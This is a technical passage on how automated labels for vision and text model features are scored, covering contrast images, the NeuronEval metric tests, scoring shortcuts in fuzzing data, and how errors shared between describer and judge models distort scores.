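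"Open water" has no such counterfactual. Removing the water from a satellite image of the sea means replacing the whole picture, perhaps with forest, farmland or a town. The describer then sees many differences at once, which depend on what the generator happened to draw. On the slides, where a concept may be the density of cells across the whole patch, counterfactuals scored 7.3 points lower than no contrast images. The public generator may have contributed to that. Generators are also imperfect on faces. The target model's representations of regenerated faces had an average similarity of 0.746 to those of the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match.

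Individual features vary a lot around these averages. Of the 512 face features, 116 had an F1 above 0.75 with random images and with counterfactuals, 60 only with random images, and 54 only with counterfactuals. More than half stayed below 0.75 with both. Keeping the better label for each feature would raise the average to 72.1 percent, but some of that gain would be luck, because the better label is picked by comparing two noisy scores on the test data.

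Real look-alikes did worse than random images in every column. The researchers conclude that real images that differ only in the one concept are rare. The retrieval method may also contribute. When the active examples come from the top tenth of responses, it targets the 95th percentile of the silent range, so some look-alikes may show the concept faintly. A describer that sees a little patterned carpet in both groups, for example, may reject "patterned carpet" even when it is the right answer.

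*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to look-alikes. Its example is a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in them. For each strongly activating image, the method finds the most similar image on which the neuron's response is below its average. The describer sees one grid of the activating images and one of the look-alikes. The paper reports more specific and more faithful labels than with activating images alone. Labels were scored without a VLM judge, for instance by generating images from a label and measuring the neuron's response to them.

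The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bouanani and colleagues used open InternVL models with 8 to 38 billion parameters. In the Meissen study, the open Qwen model also did about 6 points better with look-alikes than with no contrast images. Only GPT-4.1 did worse with them. The InternVL test compared adding look-alikes with showing active images alone, so it doesn't show whether random contrast images would have worked as well or better.

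For a later step, which picks the best label from a list of candidates, Bouanani and colleagues subtract the look-alikes mathematically. If p is the representation of an active image and n that of its look-alike, both scaled to length 1, they use

p − γ (p · n) n

where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, this removes everything that the active image shares with the look-alike. That takes out the cat, but it also takes out any part of "carton" that overlaps with the look-alike, so they recommend being able to set γ below 1. A describer's prompt has no such setting.

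The choice of contrast images can also distort comparisons between target models. When Meissen and colleagues ran the counterfactual pipeline on faces with different target models, scores ranged from 64.0 percent for DINOv2 to 69.2 percent for SigLIP, a gap of 5.2 points. Switching from look-alikes to random images with the same target model changed the score by 6 to 7 points. If two papers used different contrast images, comparing their scores could easily rank two vision models in the wrong order.

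### A check against known attributes

For the 14 face attributes with known labels, switching from random contrast images to counterfactuals raised the pipeline's score from 85.2 to 87.5 percent, close to the 88.2 percent of the correct labels. If the errors are independent and of similar size, an average over 14 attributes would vary about six times as much as one over 512 features, with a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. The 0.7-point difference between counterfactuals and correct labels therefore means very little, and even the 3-point difference between random contrast images and correct labels could be partly chance.

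The labels show errors that the average of 85.2 percent does not. With random contrast images, the pipeline called eyeglasses "Wearing Glasses" and a beard "Beard or facial hair on chin/jaw", which are fine. But it called red lipstick "Dark/Black Lipstick" and dark hair "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". An engineer who acted on either of the last two labels would be working on the wrong thing. These attributes were also easier than most. The researchers had trained a detector for each one using its known labels. Nobody had defined the autoencoder's features in advance, and they averaged only 65.9 percent with the same kind of contrast images.

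### Changing the describer

On the faces, the describer model made less difference than the images it received. With random contrast images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.9 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 65.9. Without contrast images, Qwen fell to 52.9 while GPT-4.1 fell only to 62.0. A small describer may therefore be good enough if the images are well chosen, but it is less able to make up for a poor choice. GPT-4.1 was the judge throughout, but any bias toward its own labels was evidently too weak to hide this pattern.

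Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested six Gemma models on 100 features from an autoencoder trained on bird photographs. They divided each photograph into 16 squares, had LLaVA caption each square, and gave the captions and activations to a Gemma model, which wrote the explanation. The same model then predicted the activations for new captions. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.20 for the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, and 0.35 for a model with 12 billion. The largest, with 26 billion, reached 0.33, the same as one with 4 billion. Larger models may have stopped helping because the captions had already lost detail that those models could have used.

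Because the same model did both jobs, the gain from 0.20 to 0.35 could come from better explanations, better predictions or both. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors can build up from the captions to the score, so a low score may not mean that the features are hard to interpret.

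## Turning a judge's labels into a score

To trace a low score to the feature, the description or the judge, it helps to know what goes into the score. Oikarinen and colleagues write the two-list comparison behind the evaluations in 19 studies as one formula, in a framework they call NeuronEval:

score = M(a, c)

Here, *a* lists the feature's activity on each test image, *c* lists whether each image shows the concept (as 1s and 0s, or as probabilities), and *M* is the metric that turns the two lists into one number.

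The target model supplies a, and c can come from a labelled dataset, a model such as a VLM judge, people who look at the images, or an image generator (each image made from the label counts as a 1). The judge affects the score only through c, so a carpet that it overlooks counts the same as a carpet that isn't there.

### The pet neuron

The choice of metric can change which label wins, even when c is perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with their pet neuron and its six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Four possible labels give these lists and scores (the F1 column is added here):

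| Label | c | Recall | Precision | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Overlap is the intersection over union from *Network Dissection*, counted here in whole pictures instead of areas.

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo don't enter the formula. Precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score, even though "cat" leaves out two of the three pictures that activate the neuron. Only "pet" gets an overlap of 1. F1 always ranks labels in the same order as overlap, because F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap). But an overlap of 0.5 is an F1 of 0.67, so the same labels will look better in a paper that reports F1 than in one that reports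 overlap.

Some papers swap precision and recall because they treat the concept as the truth and the neuron's activity as the prediction. High precision in those papers is high recall in the table above.

### Two tests for a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two general tests. Both begin with the list c for the correct label. The missing-labels test changes half of the 1s to 0s at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds 1s at random until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful metric should give a lower score after either change. They ran the tests on real neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. They put all the metrics on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if its score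 falls by that much for more than 90 percent of neurons in every test.

Of 18 metrics, five passed. These are F1, overlap, correlation, cosine similarity (the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors) and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every possible cut-off for a graded list. The results on real neurons for these five and some common alternatives were:

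| Metric | Score fell with labels missing (% of neurons) | Score fell with extra labels (% of neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 94 | 100 |
| Overlap | 94 | 100 |
| Correlation | 99 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 99 | 99 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 96 | 99 |
| Recall | 99 | 0 |
| Precision | 46 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 70 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 88 | 60 |

Accuracy is a poor score because most features are rare. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction γ of images and matches its label perfectly. Doubling the number of 1s in c lowers accuracy by γ, which is 0.0001 for a feature active on one image in 10,000. The same change lowers overlap by 0.5 and F1 by one third, however rare the feature is. This matters a lot for sparse autoencoders, which are trained to make features rare.

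Errors in real labels are not random, so the researchers repeated the tests with real narrower and broader categories, such as the next category up in a dictionary of word meanings. The same five metrics passed. Some of the others improved but still failed.

In a further comparison, the researchers used neurons whose function is known, mostly in the final layer of a classifier, and measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. F1 and overlap scored 0.81, and recall 0.67. Correlation may do better than F1 because it uses how active the neuron was, not only whether it was active. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one model, which doesn't change what the neurons respond to, cosine similarity's score fell from 0.90 to 0.04 (the paper's text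 gives an even larger drop than its table). Correlation's score didn't change, so it seems the safer choice, though features deep inside a model may behave differently from these neurons.

A metric that passes the tests penalises narrow labels, but when a VLM fills in c, it also penalises correct labels for the judge's misses. If a judge overlooks half of the patterned carpets and makes no other mistake, its list for the correct label "patterned carpet" is the same as the one the missing-labels test would produce, and F1 falls from 1 to about 0.67.

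### Test sets that are half active and half silent

The last row of the table concerns the test set. In their work on GPT-2, Bills and colleagues computed correlation on a mixture of the most strongly activating inputs and random ones, because scoring everything was too expensive. On a simulated neuron that is active on 1 percent of inputs, doubling the number of positive labels lowered the correlation by 0.148 with random sampling, but by only 0.003 with top-and-random sampling. Half of a top-and-random test set strongly activates the neuron, and a label that is too broad fits all of those inputs. The random half contains hardly any inputs that the label fits but that don't activate the neuron.

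The detection test for images has a similar weakness, even when it uses F1. Suppose a feature responds only to patterned carpet, which appears in 1 percent of a dataset, and another 1 percent shows plain carpet. The label "carpet" is then twice as broad as it should be. With a perfect judge, it would have a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 over the whole dataset. But in a sample of 100 active and 100 silent images, only about one silent image will show plain carpet, so the F1 will be about 0.995.

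Oikarinen and colleagues point out that extra active inputs do no harm if the formula corrects for them. In the carpet example, each silent image in the test represents 99 times as many images as each active one, so counting the plain carpet 99 times brings the precision back to about 0.5. But a random draw of 100 silent images contains no plain carpet 36 percent of the time, which leaves nothing to count, so the correction needs many more silent images to be reliable.

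Another option is to choose silent images that resemble the active ones. Paulo and colleagues similarly suggest, for text, taking counterexamples from features close to the one under test. They note that random silent passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context, because the word rarely appears in them. Hard counterexamples expose broad labels more efficiently, but the score no longer measures how well a label works on the whole dataset.

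Generated images tend to cause the opposite problem. These evaluations put a 1 in c for each image made from the label and a 0 for each image from an ordinary dataset. Some of the ordinary images also show the concept, so c is missing some 1s. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this limits such evaluations to metrics that ignore the missing 1s, and these metrics favour labels that are too narrow. The researchers suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining the two into F1.

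### Simulation and fuzzing

In detection, the judge decides only whether an image or passage contains the concept. Text pipelines also use two methods that test where the feature is active. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2, the judge predicts the feature's activity on every token (a word or piece of a word). In fuzzing, which comes from Paulo and colleagues, the software marks some tokens in each passage, and the judge returns 1 if every marked token fits the description. In the positive examples, the marked tokens are those where the feature was active.

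In one example from their fuzzing prompt, the description is about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The judge should return 1 for a passage with "tight end" marked, and 0 for a passage about offensive line coaches where the marks are on "about" and "men". Their detection prompt also tells the judge to return 0 if the tokens are "mislabeled", although detection doesn't mark any tokens. That instruction looks like a leftover from the fuzzing prompt and could confuse a judge.

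Fuzzing and detection are popular partly because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with the open language model Llama 70B costs about $590 with detection, $680 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation.

The three methods only partly agree. Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 descriptions with each method, using the same judge model. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and only 0.44 between detection and simulation. They also asked people to rate 81 descriptions against passages. Fuzzing matched these ratings best, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

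Individual features show why these scores can differ. One description, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to distinguish marked web addresses from other marked text, while the simulation judge had to identify which part of the address activated the feature. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word but was too vague about the context, and many passages contain such a verb.

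An image version of fuzzing could help separate things that nearly always appear together, such as dogs and carpets. It would outline the region where a feature is active, and the judge would decide whether the label fits that region. For a carpet feature, the outline would be on the floor, so the label "dog fur" would fail even on photographs that contain a dog.

### Scoring without the explanation

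Marks can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 text-only fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature explanations. The runs covered 500 randomly chosen features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small.

Each positive example was a passage of 17 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation was usually on the ninth. The ninth token was therefore almost always marked in the positives and almost never in the negatives. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and the text and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally did the scoring.

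The 0.979 figure is less certain than it looks, because the stored runs don't record where the marks were. Chen reconstructed their positions from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the software had placed the marks in the negatives at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the models would no longer be statistically clear. A second rule avoids this problem by using only the number of marks, and it scored 0.969. The negatives had 3.6 marks on average and the positives 1.9, because the software used different cut-offs for the two.

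Other pipelines had different giveaways. Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, no longer centres its passages by default, but it puts a mark at the same position in every negative. A rule based on that position scored 0.978 on examples that Chen built with the current code. Chen also found that 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature had already been given to the describer, because the program drew both sets using the same random seed. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against this overlap because it rewards labels that fit only the describer's examples.

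In OpenAI's simulation data, the five most strongly activating passages for each neuron come first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4 couldn't have used this rule because it didn't see the order of the passages. Chen also chose the rule after looking at the data. Still, the comparison shows that a very crude rule can beat a score of 0.160.

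We mostly don't know whether the models that scored the fuzzing runs used the marks. For each of three models, Chen found 16 examples in which the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer, and the models usually got these right. This is reassuring, but the sample is tiny. The models also tended to score higher on features for which counting the marks worked well (a rank correlation of about 0.3). The number of marks may have influenced them, or those features may have been clearer.

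Chen also tested whether the shortcut changes which features look best, using simulation scores from Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, the average score was 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on new passages cut at random positions, though some of the drop may come from other differences, such as passage length. The features stayed in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so the result casts more doubt on the level of the scores than on the ranking.

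A judge trained on such data is more worrying. Chen trained a small model to predict activity on the stored passages, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, 83 percent of that. On the new passages, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193.

The ordinary detection test for images has no marks, so these shortcuts don't apply to it, but heatmaps could create similar ones. If the heatmaps of active images have a compact bright patch and those of silent images don't, a judge could separate the two without using the label. Part of the 0.2 rise in F1 that came with heatmaps could then be due to this shortcut rather than to better descriptions. This possibility is easy to test.

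### The shuffled-explanation control

We can test whether a score measures the label by running the judge again with the same images and prompt, but with each feature's label replaced by another feature's. If the score hardly changes, it wasn't measuring the label. When the explanations were shuffled, Jev's score on Chen's new passages fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and the score of an open model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both were clearly using the explanations.

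Paulo and colleagues ran a similar check on their own pipeline. Random explanations got a median fuzzing score of 0.51, about chance, and the real ones got 0.76. This suggests that their judge was not simply answering from the marks. The marks could still have had a smaller influence, because a judge might reject everything when the explanation is plainly wrong but rely on the marks when the explanation is vague.

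The control also provides a baseline, the score for a meaningless label. This score depends on how often the judge answers 1, so it may differ between two judges or two prompts. In a test with ten active and ten silent images, a judge that always answers 1 has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, the same score that the label "dog fur" got in the first carpet example. A judge that always answers 0 gets an F1 of 0.

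Chen recommends printing the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation next to the judge's score. The judge's score counts as evidence about the explanation only if it is higher than the rule's, and if shuffling brings it down to the rule's level or below. For images, such rules could use the brightness of the heatmap or the position of an image in the batch. There is a simple limit on how well they can do:

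balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + D)

where D is the total variation distance between active and silent examples in whatever the rule uses, such as the number of marks. D is 0 if its distribution is the same in both groups and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. If the software gave negatives the same pattern of marks as positives, D would be 0 and no rule based on marks could beat guessing. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build or test it.

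A shuffled label is usually very wrong, so it is easy to outscore. On photographs of patterned carpet, "dog fur" would score far higher than "sailing boat", though both are wrong. The control shows that the judge uses the label, but not that the label is right. A harder version would swap labels between similar features, such as patterned carpet and tiled floor. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant share of explanations could not be used to tell similar features apart.

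### Why a score may be low

A low score is just as hard to interpret. In Xu and colleagues' simulation test, image neurons averaged 0.160 in LLaVA and 0.148 in InternVL 2.5. The paper's illustrated examples scored from 0.31 to 0.66, so they are not typical.

GPT-4o wrote the descriptions but was too poor at locating things to predict where in an image a neuron would be active. The researchers instead used Grounded SAM 2, which outlines whatever a phrase describes. They set the predicted activity to 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, then compared this prediction with the neuron's real activity, which varies across the image.

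The descriptions could be wrong, but there are other possible causes:

- Some of the phrases are awkward for a system that outlines objects. One neuron that responds to images has the description "words related to roads, pathways, or walkways".
- The outline may be much larger than the area where the neuron is active.
- An on/off prediction can't match graded activity, even if the outline is perfect.
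- Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Xu and colleagues show one that responds to people in some images and to a bracket in others, and a description based on five images may cover only one of the two.

A hypothetical example shows how far these can lower the score of an accurate description. Suppose a neuron is active on 5 percent of an image, and the standard deviation of its activity there equals the average. A perfect outline of the active area gives a correlation of 0.70. An outline that contains the whole active area but is four times too large gives 0.32. If the neuron also responds to something else in half of the images, the outline for the described concept will be empty in those images. Counting them as zero lowers the average to 0.16. A description that is correct about half of what the neuron does could therefore get a score like the one Xu and colleagues report.

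Their comparison of strongly activating and random samples suggests that much of the problem lies in the scoring. For image neurons, basing the description on random samples lowered the score by only 0.02. For text neurons, where GPT-4o predicted the activity token by token, the same change lowered the score from 0.240 to 0.149. The image score seems to depend much less on which samples the description is based on. People and other prominent objects appear in many photographs, so outlining one might match a neuron's activity a little even if the description is wrong. Running Grounded SAM 2 with descriptions from other neurons would show how much of the 0.160 comes from such matches.

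## How the judge's mistakes change the score

A judge can overlook a concept that an image shows, or mark one that isn't there. If these mistakes are unrelated to the feature, they pull every score toward chance level. If they happen more often on the images that activate the feature, they can give a wrong label a high score.

### How unrelated mistakes lower a score

Let p₁ be the share of active images that show the described concept, and p₀ the share of silent images that show it. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of images with the concept that it marks 1. Its specificity, t, is the share of images without the concept that it marks 0. Assume for now that s and t are the same for active and silent images.

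An active image gets a 1 if it shows the concept and the judge recognises it, or if it lacks the concept and the judge marks it anyway. With J = s + t − 1, the share of active images that get a 1 is

p₁s + (1 − p₁)(1 − t) = (1 − t) + p₁J

and the share of silent images that get a 1 is (1 − t) + p₀J. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active images marked 1 and the share of silent images marked 0. The (1 − t) terms cancel, which leaves

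balanced accuracy = ½ + J(p₁ − p₀) / 2

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that ignores the image. It is therefore the fraction of the gap between the guessing score and the true score that remains after the judge's mistakes.

Suppose 95 percent of the active images and 5 percent of the silent ones show patterned carpet. With a perfect judge, the label "patterned carpet" would score 0.95. With a judge whose sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity is 0.9 (J = 0.7), it would score 0.815. A much worse label, with p₁ − p₀ of only 0.63, would get the same score from a perfect judge.

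The same ambiguity affects the study by Meissen and colleagues, where the correct labels for 14 face attributes got an F1 of 88.2 percent. If that F1 is treated as a balanced accuracy of 0.88, which is roughly right for a test set that is half active and half silent, J(p₁ − p₀) is 0.76. That value could come from a perfect judge and loose features (p₁ − p₀ = 0.76), or from a mediocre judge (J = 0.8) and good features (p₁ − p₀ = 0.95). Comparing the judge's answers with the recorded attributes of the faces would settle the question. Anyone who has measured s and t can also invert the formula to correct a score, which a later section covers.

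### Labels that are easy to judge

If J were the same for every label, the judge's mistakes would shrink the gaps between the labels' scores without changing their order. With J = 0.5, every gap would be half as wide, so a test would need about four times as many images to detect it.

But J is unlikely to be the same for every label. A VLM can spot a sofa more reliably than a floral motif in a carpet. Suppose a feature responds to floral carpet, and two candidate labels have these (hypothetical) values:

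| Label | True balanced accuracy | J | Observed balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Floral carpet | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.725 |

The worse label gets the higher score. The judge would need a J of 0.6 on "floral carpet" for the two labels to tie. Testing more images doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the two observed values more precise.

A pipeline that writes several candidate labels and keeps the one with the highest score tends to favour labels that are easy to judge. This bias can also distort comparisons between vision models. If one model has many features for textures and another has many for whole objects, the second may look more interpretable only because the judge is better at judging objects.

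### Rare features and false alarms

Balanced accuracy depends on s and t only through their sum, so a cautious judge and a lenient one can give the same result. Other metrics treat them very differently. These are hypothetical judges working with a perfect label, one that fits every active image and no silent one:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | F1, half of images active | Precision, half active | Precision, 1% active |
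|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (s = 0.5, t = 1) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Lenient (s = 1, t = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Accurate (s = 0.9, t = 0.95) | 0.925 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The last column shows what happens when the feature is rare. If a fraction γ of the images activate the feature, a perfect label has a precision of

γs / (γs + (1 − γ)(1 − t))

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images activate the feature. The accurate judge marks 90 of these, but it also marks 5 percent of the 9,900 images that don't activate it, which adds 495. Only 90 of its 585 marks are right, or about 15 percent, even though the label is correct.

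Precision would return to 0.95 only if the judge made no more than about one false alarm per 2,000 silent images. A test with 100 silent images is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the judge makes no false alarms on all 100, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent, which would reduce precision to about 0.23.

Meissen and colleagues balance their test sets, so the precision they report, such as an average of 72.2 percent for satellite labels with random contrast images, applies only when half of the images activate the feature. It doesn't measure what share of the images that match a label in the full collection would activate the feature.

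False alarms also weaken checks on descriptions of failure groups. Suppose that 1 percent of photographs show patterned carpet, and that the pet classifier fails on 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. An engineer asks the accurate judge to find carpet photographs and measures the classifier's error rate on the ones it marks. The 585 marked photographs are expected to include 54 failures from real carpets and 49.5 from false alarms, so the measured error rate is about 18 percent, far below the true rate of 60 percent for carpet photographs.

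### When the mistakes follow the feature

So far the judge's mistakes have been unrelated to the feature's activity. Suppose instead that every active image shows patterned carpet, no silent image does, and no image contains a dog. The label "dog fur" is then wrong for every image, so p₁ and p₀ are both 0 and the formula gives 0.5 for any J.

Now suppose the judge takes 70 percent of the carpets for dog fur, along with 5 percent of the other images. It marks 70 percent of the active images and 5 percent of the silent ones, so the balanced accuracy is

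½ × (1 + 0.70 − 0.05) = 0.825

This score is higher than the 0.815 that an ordinary judge gave a good label in the earlier example. The shuffled-explanation control wouldn't expose the problem, because the judge wouldn't make the same mistake with an unrelated label.

The general formula needs separate error rates for active and silent images. Let s₁ and s₀ be the judge's sensitivity on each, and f₁ and f₀ its false-alarm rates. Then

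balanced accuracy = ½ × [1 + p₁s₁ + (1 − p₁)f₁ − p₀s₀ − (1 − p₀)f₀]

Misses can also raise a score. Suppose a feature responds only to patterned carpets that cover most of the floor. All the active images show patterned carpet, but so do 20 percent of the silent ones, where it is a small mat in a corner. The label "patterned carpet" is therefore a little too broad, and a perfect judge would give it 0.90. A judge that recognises 90 percent of the large carpets and 40 percent of the small mats, with no false alarms, would give it 0.91, because it misses most of the mats that count against the label. When the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the feature's activity, a label that beats guessing never scores higher than it would with a perfect judge.

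### Using one model as describer and judge

A describer may label photographs of carpet "dog fur" because it mistakes the weave for fur. If the same model then judges the label, it will probably make the same mistake on new photographs of carpet. Even if the model is an excellent judge overall, this mistake matters because the pipeline tests the label on the kind of image that led the model to write it. A different judge, no more accurate in general, might confuse tiled floors with chessboards. That confusion does no harm here because the describer didn't label the carpet feature "chessboard".

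When the same model is both describer and judge, scoring can still expose some of its mistakes. If it wrote "dog fur" because its examples contained dogs, it can still correctly answer 0 for a carpet without a dog. However, it is likely to miss errors of perception.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines describing and scoring text features in one prompt. It compared sparse autoencoders for a small language model by sampling 100 features from each. GPT-4o received the passages that most activated each feature, then wrote a one-sentence description, classified what triggers the feature, and gave a score from 1 to 5. A 5 means every passage fits a clear pattern, and a 1 means no pattern is visible.

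If GPT-4o misreads the passages, the error affects both its description and its judgement of whether the passages fit. The prompt includes no new passages and none on which the feature does not activate, so a description that is far too broad loses no points. The score therefore reflects p₁ in the formula but not p₀. The new autoencoder averaged 4.44, and the three closest alternatives averaged 4.15 to 4.25. GPT-4o scored them all, which makes the comparison fairer, but an autoencoder whose features follow patterns that GPT-4o easily recognises would still have an advantage.

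Zeng and colleagues also had people score 100 features with the same prompt and rubric. The people and GPT-4o gave the same score for 91 features, differed by one point for seven and by two points for two. This agreement is useful evidence because people are less likely to share GPT-4o's misreadings. But it doesn't show that the descriptions are correct, since a person and GPT-4o could both give a 5 after seeing different clear patterns. The people also worked from the same strongly activating passages, so they couldn't notice when a description was too broad either.

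GPT-4.1 judged both its own labels and Qwen3-VL-8B's for the face features, and it doesn't seem to have favoured its own. When Meissen and colleagues varied how strongly the feature responded to the describer's example images, Qwen's labels scored higher in nine of ten settings, by up to 2.5 points. The detection test also makes favouritism unlikely, because the judge receives only a short label and not the name of the model that wrote it. But if Qwen and GPT-4.1 misread images in the same way, both sets of labels would score too high and this comparison wouldn't show it.

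### Whether a judge from another family helps

The best evidence on shared mistakes comes from language models answering or grading text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Helm with 71 models and Hugging Face with 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on Helm and 42 percent on Hugging Face. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 33 and 13 percent. Mistakes in the answer keys could account for some of this agreement, since two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake.

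They then estimated what makes two models agree on wrong answers. The figures are percentage points added to the agreement rate (the bottom row is the sum of three of their estimates):

| What the two models have in common | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Same base architecture | not estimated | 7.6 |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 | 5.0 |

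Choosing a judge from another company should reduce shared mistakes, but on Helm this affects them much less than the models' accuracy does. The strongest describer and the strongest judge from a rival company may still make many of the same mistakes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 percent of cases. If their errors were independent, the second model would be wrong on 20 percent of the cases the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.21, that rises to 37 percent, so the second model catches 63 percent of the first one's mistakes instead of 80 percent.

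Adding more judges has limited value because their errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.21, averaging ten judges would reduce error about as much as averaging three or four independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28 percent of their comparisons, the difference between two systems was statistically significant only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

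A different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, the commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. A second model of Jev's type, from another vendor and built on another base model, also made correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded items.

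Some of these errors may come from the grading task itself. The paper suggests that the human graders followed conventions that the rubric didn't state, or that all the judges applied the rubric too literally. It also considers the judges' shared training and disagreement among the human graders, but its data can't separate these causes. If the rubric is the problem, every judge that uses it will make the same mistake, so replacing the judge won't help.

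For image labels, a less accurate judge can be the better choice if its confusions are different. Return to the test set in which every active image shows patterned carpet and no image contains a dog. These are hypothetical scores from two judges:

| Judge | "Patterned carpet" | "Dog fur" |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the describer | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| Less accurate model with different confusions | 0.75 | 0.55 |

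The first judge recognises 60 percent of the carpets and mistakes 5 percent of the other images for carpet. It also labels 70 percent of the carpets as fur. The second judge recognises 60 percent of the carpets too, but mistakes 10 percent of the other images for carpet. It labels only 20 percent of the carpets as fur, along with 10 percent of the other images. The correct label scores lower with the second judge than with the first, but the second judge correctly ranks carpet above fur.

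### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also distort the grades judges give. Kim and colleagues measured this by using a judge model's answers as the answer key and grading other models against them. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks a model's answer correct when it matches its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on the other 20 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 12 of them, the weaker model scores 72. A stronger model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80. It loses credit for the ten that the judge got wrong, gains credit for perhaps six shared mistakes, and scores 86. The measured difference between the two models is 14 points, while the real difference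 is 30.

This kind of favouritism can arise from shared errors alone, even if the judge doesn't recognise or prefer its own style. If a VLM says that a geometric carpet has a floral motif, a judge from the same family may make the same mistake and give the explanation full marks. A judge's preference for its own phrasing could add to this favouritism, but Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice test can't detect such a preference.

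### What current VLM judges miss

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan et al., 2026) tested VLM judges by putting known errors into good answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions about images from seven existing benchmarks, then rewrote the answers to include subtle errors. Human reviewers checked the rewritten answers and found that 1,253 deserved a lower score than the original, while the changes in another 473 should not affect the score.

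Four VLMs judged the answers at their highest reasoning setting. The table shows how often, in percent, they failed to register a real error:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give one answer a single score | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Give one answer a score on each of several criteria | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Choose the better of two answers | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
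| Score one answer with the correct one as a reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

The definition of a miss varies across the rows. In the first two, a miss means that the judge gave the erroneous answer the same score as the original. In the third, it means that the judge failed to pick the original, and in the fourth, that it gave the erroneous answer full marks. This matters because a judge that gave random scores from 1 to 5 would give both answers the same score only 20 percent of the time, so it would beat all four models by the measure in the first row.

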